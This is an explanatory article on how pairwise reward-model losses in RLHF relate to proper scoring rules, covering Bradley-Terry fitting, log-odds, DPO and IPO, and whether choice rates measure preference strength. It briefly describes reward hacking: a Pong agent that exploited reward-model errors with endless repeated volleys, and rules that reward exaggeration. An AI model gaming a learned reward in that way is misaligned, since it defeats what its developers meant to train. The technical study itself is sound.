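# Preference strength and honest text: what pairwise reward-model losses recover, and the search for proper scoring rules over free text

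## Reward models, pairwise comparisons and scoring rules

A reward model reads a user's prompt and one answer to it, and returns a single number, the reward, as an estimate of how good the answer is. Developers fit reward models to people's judgments, usually choices between two answers. They then use the reward models to train language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, or to pick the best of several answers. A proper scoring rule, an older tool from statistics and weather forecasting, grades a stated probability, such as a 70% chance of rain, against what actually happens rather than against people's choices. It is designed so that forecasters do best by stating the probability they really believe.

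### From comparisons to a trained language model

The training method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Then they train the language model to write answers that get a high reward.

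The method took its modern form before it was used to train chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players from human choices alone. Raters watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to pick the better one, call them equal or decline to compare. On the robot tasks, a learner given 700 of these answers but not the true reward did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward.

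With language models, the rater reads a prompt and two answers instead. Many interfaces also record how strongly the rater prefers one answer. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and Anthropic's early work on Claude used eight points with no tie. According to Lambert, developers most often discard the grades before training and keep only which answer won. Both answers may be wrong, since the rater only judges which is better. The rater may also be another language model. Lambert reports that academic work finds such synthetic comparisons perform about as well as human ones, though the leading laboratories still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage.

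To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of an answer into one number. In the last step, the language model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores each whole answer, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm does not maximize reward alone. It maximizes

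average reward − β × distance from the starting model

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over the answers the trained model writes, of the logarithm of how many times likelier that answer has become than it was at the start. The developer sets β. A large β keeps the model near its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to chase reward.

The penalty is there because a reward model only approximates the preferences of the people whose choices it learned from, and hard optimization exploits its errors. For example, when Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, their Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. Because the algorithm subtracts the penalty from the reward, the sizes of the rewards matter and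 not just their order.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

Comparisons are now one of several sources of reward in training. Developers also reward outputs that a program can verify, such as correct answers in mathematics or code that passes its tests. They still use reward models fitted to preferences where no such check exists. The last stage of training for DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, used both kinds of reward.

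### The Bradley-Terry formula and the pairwise loss

Suppose a reward model gives answer A the reward r(A) and answer B the reward r(B). The Bradley-Terry formula turns these into a choice probability, that is, how often A would win if raters made the same comparison many times:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The formula depends only on the reward gap, r(A) − r(B). A gap of zero gives a probability of 50%, and as the gap grows the probability approaches 100% without reaching it. Adding ten to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged, so the comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the reward scale, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to an average of zero before training on them.

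The pairwise loss measures how badly the reward model predicted one choice. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater made:

loss = −log P(chosen answer over rejected answer)

With r(A) = 2.0 and r(B) = 0.5, the gap is 1.5. Since exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, the model gives a probability of 1/1.22, or about 82%, that a rater chooses A. If the rater chooses A, the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20 with natural logarithms. If the rater chooses B, to which the model gave 18%, the loss is about 1.70.

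Training adjusts the reward model's parameters in small steps to lower the average loss over all the pairs. How strongly a single pair pushes on the gap depends on the slope of the loss, which equals the probability the model gave to the response the rater did not pick. In the example, this is 0.18 if the rater picked A and 0.82 if the rater picked B. A pair that the model already predicts with confidence therefore has little further effect. With enough comparisons and a flexible enough model, the predicted probabilities settle near the rates at which raters choose each response.

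Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a choice for each side and left out pairs that the rater could not compare. They also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make mistakes at a constant rate even when the difference is obvious. This caps every predicted probability at 95%, however large the difference in predicted reward.

Measurement by comparison is much older than machine learning. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) placed specimens on a psychological scale according to how often judges preferred one to another. Thurstone assumed that the impression a specimen makes varies from one occasion to the next, so the weaker one sometimes wins. He calculated the distance between two specimens from the proportion of wins and how widely the impressions vary. In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model in which each item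 has a positive strength s, and item 1 beats item 2 with probability s₁/(s₁ + s₂). Writing each strength as exp(r) produces the formula above. R. Duncan Luce's *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959) applied the same rule to choices among any number of options. In the closely related Elo system used in chess, the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

### Order and size

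Ordinal data give only an order, while cardinal data also give the sizes of the differences. A marathon's finishing list, with Ana first, Ben second and Carla third, is ordinal. The finishing times are cardinal, and might show that Ana beat Ben by one second and Ben beat Carla by half an hour. Nobody could work out those gaps from the list.

A choice between two answers is ordinal data, while a rating looks cardinal. Lambert's *Lecture 8* gives an example in which an annotator rates a sentence about Paris being the capital of France 4 out of 5, and in a separate task prefers a longer answer about Paris to the single word "Paris". The 4 is more informative than the preference only if the step from 3 to 4 means as much as the step from 4 to 5, and means the same to every annotator. Ratings often don't meet these conditions, so replacing them with choices can seem to lose little information.

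Christiano and colleagues say they chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently, especially on the robot tasks and on goals with no formula, such as a backflip. They report this from experience and did not measure it. In a related experiment, they replaced the human with a program that knew the true reward, then fitted one reward model to its comparisons and another to its exact scores. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably, they think, because the scale of the true rewards varied so much that the scores were hard to fit. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better. There they had clipped the rewards, keeping little more than the sign, which they say would be unsuitable for the robot tasks because the relative size of the rewards matters to learning. The experiment shows that comparisons can be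 easier to fit than scores, but not whether people are better at comparing than at rating.

A second argument, often made alongside this one, is that judging an answer is far easier than writing a good one. Lambert gives this as the reason for collecting preference data at all. It is a good reason to ask people to judge answers rather than write them, but it supports ratings just as well as comparisons.

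### Proper scoring rules

Forecasting also has the measurement problem. We can't directly observe how sure a forecaster is that it will rain tomorrow. We see only the probability she states and, a day later, whether it rained. A scoring rule combines the two into a number.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, set out the general theory. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of rain is p and states it as q. The score she expects is p times the score for stating q when it rains, plus (1 − p) times the score for stating q when it stays dry. The rule is proper if, for every p, no q gives a better expected score than q = p. It is strictly proper if every other q gives a worse one. Gneiting and Raftery write scores as rewards, so higher is better. Most recent work treats them as penalties, according to the review *Proper scoring rules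 for estimation* (2025), and the two scores below follow that convention.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. Suppose the forecaster believes 70%. If she states q, she expects a penalty of

0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21

The square is zero at q = 0.7 and positive everywhere else, so 70% is her single best statement. The remaining 0.21 comes from not knowing the weather and stays the same whatever she says. Gneiting and Raftery add the squared errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles the figures but doesn't change the best statement.

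The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The same forecaster expects

−0.7 × log q − 0.3 × log(1 − q)

The slope of this expression, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.7, where the penalty is lowest.

Suppose a forecaster who is 70% sure that an event will happen can only say yes or no, and gets 1 point if she is right. She says yes, with an expected score of 0.7, but a forecaster who is 51% or 99% sure would also say yes. Letting her state a probability doesn't solve this if she still gets the point whenever she put more than 50% on the correct answer. Gneiting and Raftery list this rule as the zero-one score. It is proper, because no other probability has a higher expected score than 70%, but not strictly proper, because any other probability above 50% has the same expected score.

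| Stated chance of rain | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (lower is better) | Expected points for the right side (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.7 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.7 |
| 99% | 0.29 | 1.39 | 0.7 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.7 |

The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper, so a forecaster gets her best expected score under either by stating her true belief, but they penalize departures from that belief differently. If she believes 70%, stating 50% or 90% increases her expected Brier penalty by the same amount. Under the log score, stating 90% adds about twice as much expected penalty as stating 50%, and a claim of certainty that turns out false receives an infinite penalty. According to LessWrong's entry on scoring rules, forecasters may feel tempted to err on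 the side of caution for this reason, although doing so does not improve their score on average.

Some natural-looking rules reward misreporting. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the stated probability q and the outcome, rather than the square of that distance. The forecaster who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.7 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q, or 0.7 − 0.4q. This falls as q rises, so she does best by claiming certainty. A person or model trained with such a rule will learn to exaggerate.

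The pairwise loss is a log score. The reward model assigns a probability to the rater choosing A, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. This makes the loss a strictly proper scoring rule for forecasts of raters' choices. But raters might prefer one answer to another 99 times in 100 because the rejected answer has a spelling mistake, or because it recommends a fatal dose of a medicine. How often raters prefer an answer therefore may not show a reward model how much better that answer is.

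The other question is whether free text can be scored so that writers do best by writing what they believe, with the confidence they actually have. The rain forecaster had a number to state, a question fixed in advance and a set day when the outcome would be known. A language model asked about a new bridge may write that it "should ease congestion in the center, at least for a while", which has none of these features.

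## What the pairwise loss recovers

Suppose raters choose answer A over answer B in a share p of repeated comparisons, and a reward model puts a reward gap of g between the two. Because the pairwise loss is a log score, its average over those comparisons has the same form as the rain forecaster's expected log penalty:

average loss = p × log(1 + exp(−g)) + (1 − p) × log(1 + exp(g))

The slope of this expression is the choice probability that the model predicts minus the true one, p, so the minimum lies where the two are equal. Solving for the gap gives

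g = log(p / (1 − p))

which is the log-odds of the choice probability. The best gap is about 1.4 if 80% of raters choose A, 2.2 if 90% do, and 4.6 if 99% do. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, state this as a lemma and describe it as a standard consequence of the theory of logistic loss. If every rater chooses A, no finite gap is best, because a wider one always does better.

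Reward gaps are meaningful only between answers to the same prompt. Raters usually compare answers to the same prompt, so their comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward scale, which can differ from prompt to prompt. An answer with a reward of 3 is not necessarily better than an answer to a different prompt with a reward of 1.

Reading the gap as a fact about the answers, rather than about the vote, requires further assumptions, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) state in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Each answer has a fixed true value. Each rater adds a personal bias to each value and picks the answer with the higher total. The difference between a rater's two biases follows a logistic distribution, which resembles a bell curve with heavier tails. Under these assumptions, and with enough comparisons, the pairwise loss recovers the true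 values up to a constant, though whether those values measure preference strength is a separate question. If the difference follows a true bell curve instead, as in Thurstone's model, the same votes give different gaps. When the share of votes for the preferred answer rises from 90% to 99%, the gap grows by a factor of 2.1 under the logistic assumption and 1.8 under the bell curve, and votes on a single pair are not enough to tell which assumption is right.

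Large gaps are also hard to estimate, because the log-odds climb steeply near 100%. Estimating 51% instead of 50% changes the gap by 0.04, while estimating 99% instead of 98% changes it by 0.7. Sun and colleagues conclude from their error bound that raters should compare answers that are fairly close in reward.

### Preferences that the formula can represent

The Bradley-Terry formula gives each answer a strength, and the odds that one answer beats another are the ratio of their strengths. This means odds must multiply along a chain. If A beats B 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1. If B beats C at the same odds, then A must beat C at 81 to 1, or 98.8% of the time.

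Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that a Bradley-Terry model can represent a set of choice probabilities if and only if each answer can be assigned a positive strength so that the odds for every compared pair equal the ratio of their strengths. Wills and colleagues give an equivalent test: for any three answers, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero. Circular preferences, as in rock-paper-scissors, fail this test, but preferences with a consistent order can fail it too. A larger network doesn't help, because the limit comes from giving each answer a single number.

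There is one way of collecting data that guarantees a fit. Suppose a developer draws the chosen answers from one source and the rejected answers from another, and that the two draws are independent once the prompt is fixed. Pukdee and colleagues show that the resulting preferences always follow a Bradley-Terry model, in which the reward is

r(answer) = log(probability that the first source writes it / probability that the second source writes it)

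Suppose a strong language model writes answer A 6% of the time and answer B 1% of the time, while a weak one writes each 2% of the time. A's strength is 6/2 = 3 and B's is 1/2 = 0.5, so A beats B with odds of 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. The reward model therefore gives high rewards to answers that probably came from the strong model, whatever makes them recognizable. If the weak model opens with a stock phrase more often than the strong one does, that phrase alone will lower the reward.

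Conversely, for any preferences that fit the formula, some pair of independent sources would produce the same choice probabilities, but the real data need not have come from independent sources. Pukdee and colleagues offer the condition mainly as a way to spot data that the formula may not suit. Some developers, for example, make the chosen answer by editing the rejected one, so the two are far from independent.

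### The closest fit

When preferences don't fit the formula, training still produces a reward model, and Pukdee and colleagues work out which one. They use the KL divergence, which section 1's training objective applied to whole answers, for an event with only two outcomes. If the true probability is p and the model predicts q, it is

KL = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

KL divergence is the extra log loss that a forecaster expects from stating q when the truth is p. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. The theorem splits the average pairwise loss into two parts. The first is a constant that reflects disagreement among raters, and no reward model can reduce it. The second is the KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, averaged over the pairs in proportion to how often raters compared them. Minimizing the loss therefore finds the Bradley-Terry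 model closest to the true preferences in KL divergence. If the true preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula and the network can express them, this model matches them exactly.

Take three answers where A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A also beats C only 90% of the time. The order is consistent, but the formula would need A to beat C 98.8% of the time. Suppose raters compare the three pairs equally often. By symmetry, the best fit has the same gap g between A and B as between B and C, and a gap of 2g between A and C. Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives

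σ(g) + σ(2g) = 0.9 + 0.9

where σ(g) is the choice probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for a gap of g. In other words, A's predicted wins against B and C must add up to its actual wins. The solution is g ≈ 1.63. The model predicts 84% for each of the neighboring pairs and 96% for A over C, so it is wrong about all three. Its average loss is only about 0.024 above the lowest possible value of 0.325, and a developer watching the loss would have little reason to suspect a problem.

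The fit also depends on which pairs the raters see:

| How often raters compare A with C | Gap between A and B | Predicted A over B | Predicted B over C | Predicted A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.20 | 90% | 90% | 98.8% |
| As often as each other pair | 1.63 | 84% | 84% | 96% |
| Ten times as often as each other pair | 1.18 | 76% | 76% | 91% |

The raters have the same preferences in every row, but the gap between A and B nearly halves because of a decision about how often to show them A and C.

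Preferences like these can easily arise if 90% of raters rank the answers A, B, C and the other 10% rank them in reverse. They can also arise if everybody agrees on the order but one in five choices is a random click. Christiano and colleagues built the same kind of constant error into their model, at a lower rate. A real minority view calls for a different response than random clicks do. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted disagreements in human preference data into ten categories and found that most came from causes such as underspecified prompts or differences over style. They argue that simple noise therefore explains rater disagreement poorly, and report that standard Bradley-Terry reward models fail to reflect the divergence.

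Pukdee and colleagues checked the theorem on synthetic data, with 16 items and a known reward function. They built one set of preferences that fitted the formula and another that didn't, but whose closest fit under the formula was the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned rewards approached the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the preferences that fitted the formula, and from 10.2 to 6.6 points for those that didn't.

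It is less clear how badly real preference data violate the formula. Wills and colleagues measure the violation by squaring the sum of log-odds around each triangle of answers and averaging over triangles. They prove that, if the probabilities stay away from 0% and 100%, a nonzero value implies a lower bound on the loss that added network capacity cannot remove. They leave a practical way to estimate the value from data to future work, and it is hard to see how to do this with one label per pair.

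### Margin and connectivity

A reward model trained on a limited number of comparisons also makes estimation errors. Pukdee and colleagues study what determines whether it still ranks two answers correctly. It does so whenever its error in the reward gap is smaller than the true gap. The ranking therefore depends on the size of the true gap, which they call the margin, and on whatever determines the error.

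They call the second factor connectivity. Suppose raters compare A with B many times, and C with D many times, but never either of the first two with either of the last two. The data then fix the gap inside each pair and leave the gap between A and C open. Two reward functions could agree on every comparison the raters made and disagree completely about A and C. Connectivity is low when this can happen for the answers on which developers will use the model. Formally, it is the smallest value, over all pairs of reward functions the network could learn, of

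(average squared disagreement about gaps on compared pairs) / (variance of their disagreement on test answers)

The proven bound on the error shrinks as connectivity rises. In simulations, connectivity was low when the rejected answers were all very bad or all very good. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

They then trained four simple reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public preference dataset, and tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following comparisons that another reward model had relabeled.

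| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues take this as evidence that both large margins and good connectivity are needed. The two datasets with many safety comparisons have large margins but connect poorly to the test, while SHP has the best connectivity but smaller margins. However, there are only four datasets, and the winner had the advantage of training on the same kind of data as the test. PKU-SafeRLHF also slightly beats HH-RLHF despite having a quarter of its connectivity and a smaller margin.

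This advice partly conflicts with the earlier warning about large gaps. When two answers are very unequal, nearly all raters choose the same one, so the order is easy to learn but the size of the gap is hard to learn. A developer who needs only a ranking would therefore want to collect different pairs than a developer who needs log-odds.

### One label per pair

All the results about log-odds assume that the data contain choice probabilities, but in practice they rarely do. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modeling with chatbot arenas, where people vote between the answers of different language models. One arena compared 130 models in more than 1.7 million votes, so each model took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In preference data for training, an answer typically appears in a single comparison, which one rater judges once, so the observed share for that pair is either 100%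 or 0%.

For a pair with one label, the loss is log(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is positive if the chosen answer has the higher reward. The loss is 0.693 at a gap of 0, 0.127 at 2, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. Once a network fits every label in its training set, scaling up all its rewards always lowers the loss further. The loss still depends on the order of the rewards, but no finite scale minimizes it.

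The size of the gap then has to come from something other than the answers or the raters. It can come from regularization, meaning any penalty or limit that discourages extreme values. If a developer adds a penalty of 0.005 × gap² to the loss for a single pair, the total is lowest at a gap of about 3.4. With a penalty a tenth as large, it is lowest at about 5.2. The length of training also matters. In the simplest case, where training adjusts the gap directly in small steps, each doubling of the number of steps eventually adds about 0.7 to the gap.

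The third influence is generalization, which can restore information about choice probabilities. Suppose the training data contain 100 pairs, each labeled once, that the network represents in nearly the same way, and that raters chose the more detailed answer in 80 of them. The network gives all 100 pairs nearly the same gap, so it can't fit every label, and it does best with a gap near log 4, or about 1.4, as if a single pair had been labeled 100 times. Sun and colleagues prove that if the true reward varies smoothly with the features the network uses, and very lopsided pairs are rare enough, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. But a network large enough to distinguish all 100 pairs can also fit the 20 dissenting labels, and then the gaps grow again.

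In the real-data experiment by Pukdee and colleagues, the reward models' average margins were between 8.8 and 11.3. Read as log-odds, these margins would imply a probability above 99.9% for a typical choice, but the models picked the right answer on 74% to 82% of the test pairs.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, gave an early analysis of the problem this causes in training a language model. The objective from section 1 is reward minus β times the distance from the starting model. The policy that maximizes it multiplies the starting model's odds of writing A rather than B by exp(gap/β). If the gap is infinite, the KL penalty stops working, and the trained model never writes B however large the developer makes β. The gap can be infinite even when people in general disagree, because a small sample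 of raters may be unanimous. If 80% of raters prefer A, three raters will all choose A about half the time.

They argue that ordinary RLHF partly escapes this problem because developers regularize the reward model and never fit it perfectly, so its reward gaps stay finite. DPO is more exposed because it has no separate reward model to underfit. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the log loss, which keeps falling as the gap widens, with a squared error. This error is smallest when the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one have risen by 1/(2β) from their starting value. If two answers, A and B, start out equally likely and raters always prefer A, DPO ends at 100% for A at any β. IPO ends at 62% when β is 1 and at 99% when β is 0.1.

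In a small test with three answers and one observed choice per pair, all consistent with a single ranking, DPO again converged on the top answer for every β tried, while IPO stayed closer to its starting policy as β rose. These are toy problems with no language model. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) lists several extensions of IPO and adds one for training under constraints. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) instead keeps a reward model and adds a KL penalty to its loss, which makes the optimal reward gap finite even when the labels all agree.

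Such methods keep the gap from growing without bound, but they don't estimate how large it should be. With one label per pair, IPO uses the same target gap for a narrow preference as for an overwhelming one, and the developer sets that target by choosing β.

### Keeping only the order

One response is to stop trying to recover the size of the reward gap between answers. In the published version of their work, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Sun, Shen and Ton argue that a reward model need not predict choice probabilities. It needs what they call order consistency, which means giving the higher reward to whichever answer is truly better. Squaring or stretching a set of positive rewards changes the gaps between them but not their ranking, so a developer who uses the rewards only to pick the best of several answers will still pick the same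 one.

The pairwise loss is one way to pursue order consistency. A simpler proposal is to split each comparison into two examples, label the chosen answer a winner and the rejected answer a loser, and train an ordinary classifier to predict from a prompt and a single answer whether that answer won. The classifier's log-odds serve as the reward. Because the labels don't record the opponent, an excellent answer that lost to a slightly better one gets the same label as a terrible answer. The classifier estimates how likely an answer is to win a randomly chosen comparison. The advantage is that developers can use any off-the-shelf classifier, including decision-tree methods that don't suit the pairwise loss.

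Sun and colleagues compared the approaches in more than 12,000 runs. They varied six base language models, two datasets of helpful and harmless dialogue, the method of sampling answers, the number of labels (5,000 to 40,000), the share of wrong labels (5% to 38%) and the random seed. Paying people for that many labels would have been impractical, so they used existing "golden" reward models in place of human raters and made wrong labels more likely when two answers had similar golden rewards. To test a learned reward model, they used it to choose the best of 500 answers, then looked up the golden reward of the chosen answer.

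The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as labels became noisier, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. This is surprising because the simulated raters made mistakes according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so the paired models assumed the correct form of noise and still did worse when there was a lot of it. Picking the best of 500 tests only the ranking, so the experiment cannot show whether either method got the gaps right. It is also weak evidence about human raters, whose disagreements may not resemble this noise.

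The same experiments also compared answers to different prompts, which the formula allows. Reward models trained on these comparisons did better than those trained on the usual same-prompt comparisons, especially where the two answers to a prompt were of similar quality. In that case the result of a same-prompt comparison is close to random, and pairing answers across prompts widens the typical difference in quality. Results from golden reward models don't show whether people can sensibly make such comparisons, for example between a poem and a piece of tax advice.

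Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of reward models on a popular benchmark. If a model is calibrated, answers that it gives a 70% chance of being preferred, for example, win 70% of the time. They found that calibration correlated strongly but not perfectly with ranking accuracy, so a developer who needs the probabilities has to check them separately.

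### Judges that state the share of raters

A developer who wants choice probabilities can also train a model to state them. Thies and colleagues point to work that trains a group of reward models whose split matches the split among annotators. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model as a judge. The judge reads a prompt and both answers, may reason in writing, and then states the probability that a rater would prefer the second answer. Because it sees both answers together instead of scoring each alone, its probabilities need not follow the Bradley-Terry formula. It could report 90% for each pairing of the three answers above.

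The experiment compared two kinds of training, each with a budget of 50,000 votes. In the first, the judge learned from 5,000 prompts with ten votes each, by imitating text that stated the observed share of votes. In the second, it learned by reinforcement learning from 50,000 prompts with one vote each, and its stated probability was rewarded by a proper scoring rule, either the Brier score or a log score with a capped penalty. The second method can work even though a single vote is a poor estimate of the share, because a judge that faces many similar prompts gets its best average reward by stating the true share.

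| Judge (Gemma-2-9B) | Squared error against vote share | Agreement with majority | Same verdict after swapping the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for a probability, no training | 0.126 | 78% | 73% |
| Imitation, ten votes per prompt | 0.097 | 83% | 84% |
| Log score, one vote per prompt | 0.093 | 85% | 88% |
| Brier score, one vote per prompt | 0.076 | 87% | 89% |

The Brier score with single votes did best on all three measures, and did so again with a second model, Qwen-2.5-7B. So for a fixed budget, adding prompts helped more than adding votes per prompt. Li and colleagues suspect that the log score did worse because its heavy penalties for confident mistakes made training unstable. The advantage over simpler methods is smaller than it appears from the first row. Temperature scaling, which moves all of the untrained judge's internal probabilities toward or away from 50% by one common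 factor, reached a squared error of 0.084 on Gemma, with slightly better calibration than the Brier-trained judge.

The votes in training and in these tests came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which compared each pair while playing a randomly assigned persona. The trained judges therefore learned to predict how a model's imitations of people split their votes, and real populations may split differently. Li and colleagues ran one test on human judgments, using PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 comparisons with three expert raters each. The Brier-trained Gemma judge agreed with the majority 73% of the time, against 66% for GPT-4. The test scored only the majority verdict, and three votes can only split 3–0 or 2–1, so it does not show whether 70% of people agree when the judge predicts 70%.

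## Why winning more often is not the same as being much better

Even a perfect estimate of how often raters choose answer A over answer B leaves open how much better A is. Getting from choice probability to preference strength takes a theory of why raters, or the same rater on two occasions, choose differently. The usual one is the random utility model from economics and psychology, which underlies the assumptions of Sun and colleagues in section 2. Spelled out for reward models, it has five premises:

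1. Each rater has a value for each answer, and the difference between two values is how much better the rater finds one answer than the other.
2. When comparing two answers, the rater adds a random error to each value and picks the higher total.
3. The error has the same spread in every comparison.
4. The difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution.
5. All raters share one set of values.

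If all five are true, the log-odds that the pairwise loss recovers are proportional to the difference in value, and reward gaps measure preference strength on every prompt.

Some recorded choices don't reflect how a rater values the answers. Someone may have no preference between a sonnet and a limerick, or no way to compare them, but an interface that forces a choice still records a win for one of them. Raters may also click at random, which Christiano and colleagues assumed happens 10% of the time. At that rate, the worse answer wins at least 5% of comparisons, so a reward model fitted without correcting for random clicks never learns a gap above log 19, or about 2.9, however bad the worse answer is.

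The logistic shape is mostly a convenience. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry formula follows if the perceived quality of each answer varies according to a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with the same shape for every answer. There is no strong reason to think that people err in exactly this way, and the money values that raters gave in Whitfill and Slocum's *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) are more sharply peaked than a logistic curve. But if the other premises hold, a wrong curve only stretches or compresses the scale, and the pair with the larger difference in value still gets the larger gap. Unequal spread or a lack of shared values does more damage, because it can reverse that order.

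### A spelling fix and a medical correction

Write v(A) and v(B) for the values of two answers to prompt x, and s(x) for the spread of the raters' error on that prompt. A rater picks A when the difference in value plus the error is above zero. If the error is logistic, this happens with probability

P(A chosen over B) = σ((v(A) − v(B)) / s(x))

where σ is the Bradley-Terry curve. The pairwise loss is lowest when the reward gap equals the log-odds of this probability, so

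reward gap = (v(A) − v(B)) / s(x)

The reward gap is the value gap divided by the size of the raters' error on that prompt. If the error is ten times as large on one prompt as on another, the same reward gap corresponds to a value gap ten times as large.

Whitfill and Slocum use an example like the spelling mistake and the fatal dose in section 1: fixing an obvious spelling error and correcting dangerous medical advice both win nearly 100% of the time. With some made-up values, the arithmetic might look like this:

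| Improvement | Value gap | Spread of error | Reward gap | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a spelling error | 0.46 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 99% |
| Correcting dangerous medical advice | 46 | 10 | 4.6 | 99% |

The medical correction is worth a hundred times as much as the spelling fix but gets the same reward gap. The spreads might differ because judging the medical answers takes knowledge, and those answers may also differ in length, tone and detail. Anyone can spot the spelling error, and if the answers are otherwise identical, nothing else sways the choice. If the bad medical advice is well written and only 80% of raters choose the safe answer, the medical correction's reward gap falls to 1.4, less than a third of the gap for the spelling fix.

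More comparisons don't show how much better one response is than another, because multiplying all the values and the error spread on one prompt by 100 leaves every choice probability on that prompt unchanged. The comparisons determine the ratio of value differences to error spread, but not the size of either.

### Does the spread really vary?

Economists and psychologists have studied a closely related question for decades. They call the standard assumption simple scalability: how often one option beats another depends only on where the two sit on a single scale of value. The moderate utility model of He and Natenzon relaxes it. As *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) presents the model, the choice probability is

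P(A chosen over B) = F((u(A) − u(B)) / d(A, B))

where u is value, F is an increasing curve such as σ, and d is a distance between the two options. This is the same ratio as above, except that the divisor can now change from pair to pair. Even gaps between answers to a single prompt may then be in different units. When a developer makes the chosen answer by lightly editing the rejected one, the two are very close together, so d is small and a minor improvement can produce a large gap.

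Unequal error is hard to test for. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) discusses an experiment by Clithero in which people chose between snacks. KitKat beat M&M's 84% of the time, and M&M's beat fruit snacks 58% of the time. Under simple scalability, KitKat should beat fruit snacks more than 84% of the time, but it won only 61% of the time. One explanation is that people find it harder to compare chocolate with fruit than chocolate with chocolate.

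But people with different tastes can produce the same figures without making any errors. Suppose everybody always chooses according to one of these rankings:

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat | M&M's | Fruit snacks |
| 23% | Fruit snacks | KitKat | M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit snacks | M&M's | KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat | Fruit snacks | M&M's |

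KitKat beats M&M's in every row except the third, so it wins 84% of the time, and the other two percentages also match. Si built a statistical test that allows for any such mixture of people. In the snack data, and in a second experiment on how similar images look, differences in taste explained the choices better than differences in difficulty did. Some patterns, however, do require unequal difficulty. For example, no mixture of people who each satisfy simple scalability can produce a result where A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C only 60% of the time.

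So a poor fit to the Bradley-Terry formula in pooled data is weak evidence that error varies, and a good fit is weak evidence that it doesn't, at least across prompts. A good fit can't settle the matter because changing s(x) for a whole prompt has no detectable effect on the choices. Si's two experiments each concern a single kind of judgment, so they provide little evidence about whether people are as error-prone about drug doses as about spelling.

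### Other losses on the same labels

Changing the pairwise loss alone cannot reveal how much better the preferred response is, because each label records only whether the rater chose A. If a spelling fix and a medical correction both win 99% of the time, their labels are statistically identical, and no training method can treat them differently without other information.

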